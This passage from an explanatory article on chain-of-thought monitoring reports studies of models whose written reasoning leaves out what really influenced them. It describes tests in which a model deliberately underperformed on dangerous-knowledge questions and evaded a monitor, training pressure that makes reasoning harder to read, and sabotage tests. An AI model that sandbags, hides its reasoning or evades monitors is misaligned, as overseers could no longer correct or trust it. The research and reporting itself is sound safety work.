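Most of the detail's influence seems to have passed through the written reasoning, although the reasoning did not give the detail as a reason. To test whether the model took the detail into account only at the end, the researchers took reasoning that it had produced without the detail, and added the detail once the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

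In the tank example, a model might need to write down the pressures at minutes 40 and 80 but have a slight preference for reassuring answers. That preference could lower each estimate a little without requiring any extra steps. A scheme that required many steps of planning would be harder to leave out of the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour needs a long enough run of consecutive passes devoted mainly to it. The July 2025 experiment probably tested behaviour of this kind. Their experiments covered only harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it is unclear how often dangerous behaviour needs such a long run.

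### Pressure on the text during training

Training can also make the reasoning a model needs to write out harder to read. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct result regardless of how the model reached it. With enough of this training, the text could drift away from ordinary language while remaining useful to the model.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable may teach it to write such reasoning without changing how it makes decisions. Rewarding only the final answer can also have some of this effect, since the same parameters produce both the answer and the reasoning. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may also, over several generations of models, select for reasoning that the monitor does not flag.

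Korbak and colleagues think that training the reasoning text directly might sometimes make models safer by enough to justify some loss of monitorability. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI has published such measurements for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

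| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success in following instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Share of deliberate, concealed wrong answers that a monitor detected from the chain of thought | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Hidden mathematics problems solved without detection when they needed long reasoning | None | None |

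The UK AI Security Institute measured the time horizons, which are roughly how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model can usually solve. They increased almost ninefold, so many more tasks now fall outside the limit. The instruction-following figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. They matter because a model that can control what it writes may also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

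In the test of wrong answers, OpenAI told the models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. OpenAI counted only wrong answers to questions the model had otherwise answered correctly, so they fit the definition of deception used here. OpenAI's general monitor, which reads the final answers as well as the reasoning, caught almost none of them from either model.

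This is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on a predictor, because a deliberately wrong forecast looks the same as an honest mistake. Monitors do better when a model has to take suspicious actions. In a test of sabotage in a programming environment, a specialised monitor that could see both the model's actions and its reasoning caught almost all of the sabotage.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the limit still works. In that test, the models had to secretly solve mathematics problems while programming. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them while programming, but a monitor always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no chain of thought.

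Astra's monitorability also fell when nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The difference between the models narrowed when Astra wrote more, consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But in some tests, such as one involving health questions, even the longer chains of thought contained a plausible reason for the answer that was unrelated to what had influenced it.

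### Whether a deeper network caused the decline

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers claims that Astra is a looped transformer. The safety experts it cites worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

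Sheffield and colleagues say Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They think greater depth could have contributed significantly to the decline but call the cause unclear. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It adds that this control rose along with the model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, so the two may share a cause.

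A model can also do more unseen reasoning without becoming deeper. Suppose the model in the tank example learned a rule that covered ten minutes at a time. It would compute the pressure at minute 100 in ten layers, and the pressures for minutes 40 and 80 would never appear in the text. Its opaque serial depth would not change, because that measures how much unseen reasoning the architecture allows, while training determines how well the model uses that capacity.

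Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without a chain of thought. Developers can calculate depth before training, when the design is still easy to change, whereas the direct tests require a trained model.

OpenAI expects that similar declines in later models would soon make it much less confident that its current monitoring systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control, and whether monitors could read a model's activations instead. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify that limit.
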